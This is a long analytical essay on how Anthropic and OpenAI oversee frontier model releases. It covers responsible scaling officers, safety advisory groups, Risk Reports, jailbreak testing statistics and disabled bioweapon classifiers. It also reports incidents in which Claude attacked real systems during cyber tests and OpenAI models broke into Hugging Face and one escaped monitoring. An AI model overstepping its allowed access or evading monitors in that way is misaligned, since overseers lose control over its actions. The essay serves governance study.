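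All of these figures depend on the attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed, which they rarely are. Testers tend to reword tricks they already know, and 100 versions of one trick may be little more informative than a single attempt. Testers learn almost nothing from them about tricks that nobody tried, so the real success rate could be well above 3%.

The 87% figure can also be misleading. Suppose 1% of all methods always work and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen method 200 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries 200 randomly chosen methods still has about an 87% chance and can reuse the successful one for every later request.

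An officer judging adequacy would therefore want to know who made the attempts and how varied the attempts were. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. A hundred failed attempts by that institute would be far better evidence than a hundred by people following a script, though either would satisfy the rule.

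### When procedure and safety come apart

Following the procedure and having adequate safeguards are separate facts about a release, so there are four combinations.

| | Safeguards adequate | Safeguards inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure followed** | Testers make every required attempt, using the methods that real attackers would use, and the filter holds. | All 100 required attempts fail, but the testers tried only one kind of trick, and another kind works easily. |
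| **Procedure not followed** | Testers finish a few days late because they were improving the test, which then shows that the model is far from dangerous. | Managers skip the filter test to meet a launch date, and the filter fails against a jailbreak that is already public. |

An officer who only verifies procedure can tell whether a company followed its framework, but not whether its safeguards are enough. That officer would pass the company whose testers tried only one kind of trick and report the company whose test was late. The report would be correct, but the company that passed would be more dangerous.

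Procedure can matter even when the safeguards are good. Before a release, nobody knows for certain whether they are good, and skipping a test removes some of the evidence that would help people find out. A release that leads to no harm doesn't settle the question either. Few people want to make such weapons and fewer know how, so a company with weak safeguards may have been lucky.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

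In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, and manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers. But the classifiers had been off for one large group of users for about nine months, though a reader of the report would probably have put the company in the top left of the table.

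*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in the company's bioweapon safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August. The classifiers checked nothing on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers from May 2025, when the company released its first models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges in that period, and the vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", the less sophisticated attackers in its scheme.

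The cause was a setting, attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone checking for alerts would have found none and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

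The red-teaming transcripts deserved a closer look. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could ask about weapons all day without seeming suspicious. By subtraction, 378 red-teaming transcripts came from outside Anthropic's own teams. If an attacker had written five of them, staff choosing their 30 at random from the 378 would have had about a one in three chance of reading at least one of the five.

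Anthropic also argued that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated conversations over weeks, so a few exchanges would be unlikely to provide it. That is plausible for a beginner who needs help with everything. Thezvi objects that someone further along might be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve.

Anthropic then revised its February verdict from "very low" to "low". It hadn't found any harm, so the revision reflected less trust in its own controls. Contractors at a data-labelling vendor had also exploited a flaw to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. Anthropic wrote that such problems made it more likely that there were others it didn't yet know about.

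The case suggests that an adequacy judgement can rest on a fact nobody has verified. In February, Anthropic relied partly on the belief that only users it had vetted itself had access without the classifiers. An officer could have tested that belief by sending a harmless message, designed to set off the classifier, through every route into the models and checking for an alert. This would have been a procedural check, which expertise in biology could not have replaced.

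A gap in a filter's coverage can matter more than the filter's quality. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of dangerous requests arrive by a route where it is off. About 3% get through in total (0.98 × 1% + 2%), three times the rate you would expect from testing the filter alone. Improving the filter to stop 99.9% would only lower the total to 2.1%.

But the missing fact changed Anthropic's verdict by only one step, because the verdict also depended on other things, such as how hard it is to make a weapon. Choosing which facts to verify also takes judgement. A large company has far more settings than an officer could check, and in this case someone had to realise that an internal flag could affect 50,000 people outside the company.

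Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases of its models attacking real systems during cyber tests. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR discovered that the scan had missed some with internet access, and they found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

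### Holding people to a judgement

Judgements like these may seem too discretionary to hold anyone accountable for. An officer who approves a bad release can say that the argument looked strong at the time, and critics will have no broken rule to point to, as they would if a deadline had been missed or a required test skipped. The officer can also be sincerely wrong, since people who want a release to go ahead may find the case for it more convincing than they should.

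One reply is that a company can set its criteria before it sees the results. OpenAI does this for its automated tests, deciding in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. In the example of the filter, the company could name several kinds of attack beforehand and set a maximum success rate for each. Choosing those numbers would still take judgement, but nobody could tailor them to the results. This works only if the company keeps to its criteria. Thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

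Written reasons also make it easier to hold someone responsible. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations. Anthropic's February report listed the protections the company was relying on, so readers could later see which one had been missing.

Published dissent lets outsiders see whether the officer had heard the best objections. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared alongside an internal review and an independent one by METR. In August 2026, Anthropic went further and published a review of its misalignment chapter written by a copy of Claude Mythos 5. According to Clubic, the review described one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because it relied on filters that were meant to exclude data from training but had repeatedly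 failed. The filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A company's own model is hardly independent, but it raised a specific objection that people could check.

Dissent counts for less if the company can suppress it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review of the same chapter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

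None of these constraints guarantees a good decision, but together they help others tell an honest mistake from a careless one. Similarly, a medical board can discipline a doctor for poor judgement even if no rule specified the treatment, because other doctors can read the notes and say what a competent colleague would have done. Frontier AI has fewer experienced people to ask and much less agreement about what competent practice is, so an officer's critics may disagree with one another as much as with the officer.

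## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are the main judges of whether its safeguards are good enough. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes the officer's job. That version was probably still in force in mid-November, when the latest dated entry Zinner found on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report.

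Anthropic lists six duties for the officer. The list is open-ended, so the officer may do more than this.

| Duty | Verifying or judging? | What the officer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes to the policy | Neither; this is writing rules | Whether the rules still fit the dangers |
| Approving development and deployment decisions, based on risk assessments | Judging | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead |
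| Reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships | Mostly verifying | Whether a contract is consistent with the policy |
| Overseeing implementation, including sufficient resources | Both | Whether staff are doing the work, and whether they have enough people and money to do it well |
| Receiving and addressing reports of noncompliance | Mostly verifying | Whether a breach happened, and how much it mattered |
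| Interpreting and applying the policy | Neither; this settles what the rules mean | Which reading of an unclear rule to use |

Even reviewing a contract can take judgement. A partner might want to use Claude without the biology classifiers. Anthropic allows exemptions for trusted users, with access controls. The officer can check whether the contract includes those controls, but somebody still has to decide whether the partner is trustworthy.

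Checking that staff ran the required tests presumably falls under the officer's duty to oversee implementation, though the policy doesn't list it separately. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy and a third-party review of procedure about once a year, but it doesn't put the officer in charge of either. As written, the policy makes the officer primarily a decision-maker, and other people can do much of the systematic checking.

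The officer can also propose a rule, interpret it, approve a release under it and receive the complaint that the release broke it. The board must approve changes to the wording, but Anthropic doesn't require anyone to approve the officer's interpretations.

### Who has held the post

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have been Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, a physicist, took over in October 2024.

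It is less clear who holds the post now, because Anthropic doesn't name the officer in the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, listed the "CSO" among those who could veto big advances in capability. Kaplan is the chief science officer, so he was probably still the Responsible Scaling Officer then. But NDTV names McCandlish as the current officer. If NDTV is right, the post has returned to its first holder, probably after February.

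Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) says Kaplan is responsible for technical research, evaluating models and reducing the risks of advanced AI, and McCandlish for preparing ever larger models. Either man should be able to follow the technical evidence in a Risk Report, which a compliance lawyer might struggle to do. However, McCandlish would be approving models he had helped to prepare.

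Little is public about the officer's staff. Anthropic expects the officer to make sure the policy gets enough resources, but it doesn't specify a deputy, team or budget for the post. Internal experts assess the risks and write the reports, so the officer depends heavily on their work. An officer without independent staff could read their reports closely but would have no practical way to repeat their tests.

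### Approving a Risk Report

To produce a Risk Report, those experts assess each threat and write a draft. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders too. Anthropic says only that it "may" use this feedback to improve the report, so the experts can leave an objection unanswered.

The report then goes to the chief executive and the officer, along with the internal feedback and any available outside comments. The two of them make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, help choose and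 oversee the board.

Sending the feedback to the directors is a useful protection. If an engineer objects that a monitoring system checks too little traffic, the directors will see the objection even if the chief executive and the officer rejected it, but only after those two have decided.

The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves in one situation, when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that its own models add relatively little to the danger from everyone else's. That argument is tempting for any company with competitors, so it makes sense to take the decision away from the two executives who might find it most convenient.

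The rule has two gaps. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the analysis played a "major" role, though the chief executive and the officer are the obvious candidates. The rule also depends on the kind of argument, not the amount of risk. If Anthropic reported a high risk but justified it entirely by the models' benefits, the policy wouldn't require the board's approval.

Approval by the Trust may also be a weaker check than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. It also describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that is right, the trustees may be better at noticing a conflict of interest than a bad experiment.

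Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The report goes to both of them for "final review and approval", which most naturally means that both have to agree, and that would give the officer a veto. Thezvi's list of people with a veto fits that reading. But a veto over a Risk Report would be strange, because most of the models it covers are already public. Refusing to sign could delay the report, possibly past its six-month deadline, while people kept using the models.

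The officer has more leverage over a new release, since approving deployment decisions is a separate duty. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do both, a veto holds only while the chief executive accepts it. Adding a sentence to the policy that sends unresolved disagreements to the board would help.

### What changed between versions 1.0 and 3.4

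According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. An officer who found the protections inadequate therefore didn't have to decide what should happen next.

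Version 2.0, from October 2024, gave the officer more duties and much more to judge. Anthropic dropped the tests it had specified in advance and asked instead for a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. For its third safety level, it stopped listing safeguards in detail and stated the results they should achieve. It also introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards, and called for internal critics and outside experts to comment on the assessments.

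This was because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance had become awkward. Some of the old rules had also proved impossible to apply, including the sixfold buffer, which nobody could measure. As a result, the officer had lost much of the original checklist more than a year before the 2026 rewrite.

With version 3.0, Anthropic moved from fixed safety levels to strong arguments and dropped its promise to pause training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old promise as a binary trigger that would stop training past a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. An officer who finds an argument weak now also has to help decide what consequences that should have for the company.

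That gives the officer more to judge, but Version 3.4 also contains many exact rules to check. Risk Reports have deadlines, and each one must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must disclose every redaction and give the full text to at least 200 employees. An inspector could verify all of this from dates and mailing lists.

Most of these rules are about the report, though, whereas the exact rules in version 1.0 covered which tasks to use in tests, how often to test, and how much computing power to spend on elicitation. Confirming that Anthropic had met every reporting deadline in version 3.4 would show very little about whether a model was dangerous.

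One of the newer rules connects the paperwork to the safeguards by requiring Anthropic to keep protections working as its Risk Reports describe them, or to track and report any noteworthy departure. Each report therefore gives the officer new factual claims to verify. February's included claims about the classifiers that turned out to be off for tens of thousands of contractors. Anthropic can depart from its description and still comply by reporting the change, but it should make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

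Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in its first five months. Two of the amendments, in April and July, changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under the July amendment, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that the overall rate of progress stays constant or falls. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might continue without accelerating.

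That amendment took effect on 8 July, and METR later considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. The timing could look suspicious because the chief executive and the officer, who propose changes to the policy, had ruled out one way of meeting the threshold just before they had to say whether the company had met it. But Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the amended threshold, so if the aim was to avoid that announcement, the amendment failed.

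### The argument over the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was the danger of pausing alone while competitors continued. The company acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, connects this to a wider strategy. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good safety practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff and customers, and that they spread faster when the leading company has them. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An officer who accepts this theory always has some reason to approve the next model, because it could help Anthropic stay ahead.

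*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic insider published the same day as the new version, adds that people had misunderstood the old one. The company had always been able to revise it, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake, according to another critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

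Critics accept that the warning was there. Thezvi complains that many people relied on the promises when they made important decisions, and that the new version offers little to rely on. Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes, and it decides for itself what counts as a "strong argument". Thezvi concludes that the policy now depends on trust and that readers should treat it as a plan that contains no commitments.

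The reporting rules are commitments, and Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else and is about to build a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors can all make such an argument, it will also wait, if necessary, to match them. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and it is hard to hold the company to these promises because they depend on what its competitors are doing in private.

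Thezvi's argument about the industry-wide recommendations is stronger. Anthropic presents them as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, so by its own account a company that does less leaves some of the risk in place. Anthropic can correctly reply that no developer can make the whole industry safe, but some of the recommendations concern dangers largely within a single company's control, such as the theft of its own model weights.

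Competition explains why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause, but not why its standards became less exact. A company could keep precise thresholds, announce whenever it crossed one without the matching safeguards, and carry on to stay competitive. An officer could still check those thresholds, and outsiders would know when the safeguards were lacking. To justify the vaguer standards, Anthropic needs its other argument, that nobody can yet specify the right tests in advance. The failures of its earlier rules are fairly good evidence for this.

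### Reporting a breach

An engineer might notice that a protection described in the latest Risk Report is switched off for some users. Under version 3.4, the engineer can report this anonymously or by name, either to the officer or to someone else. The alternatives must include at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer.

Anthropic then has to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report proves accurate and document what it found. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. This is sensible, since managers who wanted to hide a complaint would probably call it unsubstantiated. If a report is accurate and involves a material safety risk, the company has to tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional.

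Version 3.4 moves the duty of alerting the board from the officer to the company. This is reasonable now that several people can receive reports, because the officer may not be the first to hear of a breach. But it also means that no particular person is clearly at fault if the board is never told.

As under version 2.2, reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board. Anthropic makes no similar provision for reports about the chief executive, who makes the most important decisions jointly with the officer. An employee with a complaint about both the officer and the chief executive could have trouble finding someone independent to hear it, because an executive who doesn't report to the officer may well report to the chief executive.

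All of this is for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a safeguard follows the rules but is too weak has no breach to report. That employee would do better to comment on the draft Risk Report, because the board will receive the comments. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Employees need to see the evidence to offer useful criticism, and fewer of them are now guaranteed to see all of it. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the fully unredacted Risk Report with every employee who had regular clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's stated reasons were that some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, and that the company is growing. The change probably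 makes leaks less likely, but employees who see only the redacted version may lack the information they would need to object.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

On the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's AI-written article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) repeated this, based only on the headline and introduction of the newspaper's story. The newspaper was probably referring to Anthropic's statement, in the prospectus it amended on 10 November, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", meaning the threshold for automated AI research. "Activated" suggests instead that someone had switched on new safeguards.

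Anthropic had arrived at that statement in stages, which Zinner traced through three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration in its research only after it had happened. In the version of 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the version of 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold and deleted a line saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding it.

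The prospectus attributes the decision to "we". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the policy doesn't specify who decides, between Risk Reports, that the company has met a threshold. The officer probably took part, since deciding how to apply the policy is one of the officer's duties. But neither the policy nor the part of the filing Zinner quotes shows whether the officer made the decision alone, made it with the chief executive, or only advised.

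The public evidence is not enough to judge whether the decision was right. In August, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. This is so close to the threshold that small choices about how to measure progress could change the answer. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

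The November decision rested on expected progress, which is even harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic had kept some of its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment to avoid helping other developers. Using forecasts is reasonable, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done. But investors had to take the company's word about the forecasts.

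Anthropic had already begun much of what the threshold calls for. It had launched the ambitious security research projects in its plan for this level by April 2026, and had already declared complete the plan's goal of outdoing the bug bounty participants. Other parts of the plan are harder to finish, such as an "eyes on everything" system that would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from employees or the models.

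Some duties depend on which models count as "highly capable", which is unresolved. If a Risk Report covers such a model and redacts important information, Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It had not concluded this about Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, so a strict reader could say that no highly capable model exists yet and the duty does not yet apply. But Anthropic also wrote that it intended the threshold to reflect its definition of highly capable models, which suggests that any model that meets the threshold is highly capable.

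The policy lets the officer choose between these readings. The choice may make little practical difference for external review, since METR had already reviewed parts of the August report. It could matter more for the promise to delay development when Anthropic is clearly ahead, because that promise applies only if the company has a highly capable model or will soon have one. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor is about to build such a model, which Anthropic would rarely have in a close race.

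### Before a model works inside the company

The research threshold concerns what models do inside Anthropic, often before the public can use them. The officer's approval matters most here, because the published analysis may come later. Risk Reports have to cover riskier internal models, including, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic decides, between Risk Reports, that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report then has to explain how the company decided to use the model internally, and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but Anthropic doesn't define "relevant". If the term covers starting to use a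 model internally, the officer has to approve that use beforehand; otherwise, the policy may require no approval until the next Risk Report.

Amodei announced another safeguard on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. If the 14-day wait and the 30-day deadline for the public analysis began together, Anthropic could use a model to improve its successors for 16 days before the analysis was due.

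Amodei also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and he said that Anthropic would postpone the early training of the next one beyond January if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. The deployment delay had already let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, though that count doesn't show how many serious ones remain. Someone will have to judge in January whether the progress is enough, and the policy would give the officer a part in that decision if the decision counts as relevant.

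The 14-day wait looks much easier to verify. An officer could compare the date a model became available with the access logs of the teams that build new models. But the officer would first have to decide what counts as improving a future model's capabilities. Designing a training method for the next model clearly counts. Fixing a bug in the training software might also count, as might writing a test that researchers later use to choose between two designs.

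## OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and Safety Advisory Group

No single officer at OpenAI has the powers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The company divides them among its Safety Advisory Group, its leadership and its board. The Head of Preparedness has the most similar title, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention that position.

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025. Most of the text dates from December 2023, according to Constantin. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite it announced in August 2026, and it was still using version 2's definitions in September.

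### From the tests to the decision

In version 2, OpenAI divides the work like this:

| Who | Role | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical teams | Produce the evidence | Run the tests, build the safeguards and write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports |
| Safety Advisory Group | Verifies and judges | Oversees adherence to the framework, assesses residual risk and makes a recommendation |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Decides | Accepts any residual risk and approves or refuses the release |
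| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees | Reviews decisions and can demand reports |
| Full board | Can overrule | Reverses a decision or orders a different course |

The advisory group has to verify procedure as well as judge adequacy. Before recommending a release, it has to be "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A member who has merely seen no proof of danger should therefore ask for more evidence.

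The group decides a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm, so it influences what staff test for. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That decision could matter more than any recommendation, because a model outside the framework doesn't need a Capabilities Report.

The group advises on releases but does not decide them. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If a filter has one weak spot, fixing it and keeping the launch date makes sense. But members who doubt the whole case for a release may find it hard to express their doubts as a targeted fix.

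### When the chief executive disagrees

OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, so a member who has opposed several releases may need another term from the person who wanted those releases. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

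Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster". If the group asked for another month of tests, the chief executive could release the model the next day. Somebody has to make the final decision, and it is reasonable to give it to a person the board can hold responsible. If a release needed the group's approval and the group had no deadline, it could block the release indefinitely without explaining what evidence would satisfy it.

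Suppose the group finds a model's misuse filters too weak and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The group's documented reasoning should include the objection, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to recording why leadership rejected it. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments, but it could explain why it considered the model safe without mentioning that the group disagreed. An employee could learn of the disagreement by requesting a summary of the group's recommendation, unless OpenAI withheld it as highly sensitive.

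The board is the real check on leadership because it can delay releases, which the advisory group cannot do. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. It also said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

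They can use it only if they know there is a disagreement. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes", which may or may not include every recommendation that leadership rejects. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, automatically receive the internal criticism of each Risk Report.

The committee also has to understand the disagreement. Directors often depend on management to explain technical disputes, which is a problem when management is one of the parties. OpenAI has appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at the company, to the committee. He should be able to read a Safeguards Report without much help.

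OpenAI's leadership also has more control over its safety framework than Anthropic's leadership has over its own. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does on releases. OpenAI's board can reverse a change but doesn't have to approve it first, whereas Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy.

### The Head of Preparedness

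In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. The post was in Safety Systems, the part of the company that tests models and builds safeguards. According to the listing, the person hired would lead the technical strategy behind the framework, including capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations, and make sure test results informed launch decisions.

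The Head of Preparedness has a mainly technical job, which is to produce good evidence and safeguards that work. Other people judge whether they are sufficient. The closest equivalents at Anthropic are the experts who write the Risk Reports, not the officer who approves them. But anyone who designs a test has to judge whether it measures the right thing, and the advisory group will see the evidence largely as the technical teams present it.

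The post has changed hands often. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, was the first to lead the Preparedness team and moved to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela followed him and stepped down in spring 2025. OpenAI then seems to have left the post empty until Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026.

The advisory group continued without a Head of Preparedness. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including every decision about which mitigations were necessary. She seems to have had more influence than the word "advisory" suggests, since leadership could still overrule her but may rarely have wanted to.

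A former employee, however, told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Anyone checking procedure has to be able to answer those questions. This is one anonymous account from before version 2 took effect, and the right to request summaries may have improved matters since.

### The team that OpenAI says still exists

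The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. After about five months as Head of Preparedness, Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

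On 18 August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical abilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both accounts describe separate people handling separate subjects, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. The spokesperson's statement doesn't include the name of a new Head of Preparedness.

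There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that its members may know the models less well than the engineers who build them. Specialists inside the engineering teams could notice a problem earlier and fix it faster.

But some dangers come from a combination of abilities. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was about whether a model with strong cyber skills also had long-range autonomy. Autonomy is not one of the three subjects on the spokesperson's list, so it isn't obvious which research leader would be responsible for noticing that combination. Jain or the advisory group would have to do it. Jain also oversees people who build safeguards, so she would sometimes be assessing her own department's work.

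The reorganisation didn't break any rule in the framework, which doesn't require OpenAI to have a Preparedness team. The framework requires leadership to provide resources for the work but sets no minimum. An officer who only verified procedure would have had nothing to report, even if the change had made the company's tests much weaker.

Other safety leaders left around the same time. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, departed in July as OpenAI moved safety work back into its research organisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes his exit as one of a series of departures from the safety and alignment teams, and adds that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. OpenAI had earlier dissolved its AGI readiness team and its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

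Turnover like this makes good records more important. A new safety lead can read last year's test scores, but may not be able to learn why a colleague who has since left found them reassuring. The advisory group's one-year terms create a similar problem, which is presumably why OpenAI allows reappointment.

### New requirements after the Hugging Face breach

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added more points where work must stop until it meets a requirement.

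OpenAI first paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour) for about two weeks. It also made its new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required the system to run whenever Astra, then its next model, uses tools. The model that escaped had not been monitored this way. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

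The new rule leaves less room for that mistake, because staff no longer have to predict whether a particular model is dangerous enough to watch, only whether it is at least as capable as Sol. An officer could compare the list of training runs with the monitoring logs, and would have good reason to, because a team that was short of time might well ask for an exemption. According to Constantin, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run uses, so on the same hardware a 50-day run would take about 60 days.

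Executives described the August pause in different ways. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". That leaves the decision to leadership's impression of the danger. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, described a firmer condition in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

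OpenAI also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before employees use it internally, and lists this among its protections for GPT-6 Astra. "Blocking" presumably means that employees can't use the model until it passes. If so, a failed test would constrain OpenAI more directly than the advisory group's disapproval, which leadership can set aside. How much more depends on who sets the pass mark and who can waive it.

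Safety cases are a more ambitious change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Judgement would then come much earlier, because somebody would have to find the safety case convincing before the model was finished. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

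By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach, so these reviews judge adequacy.

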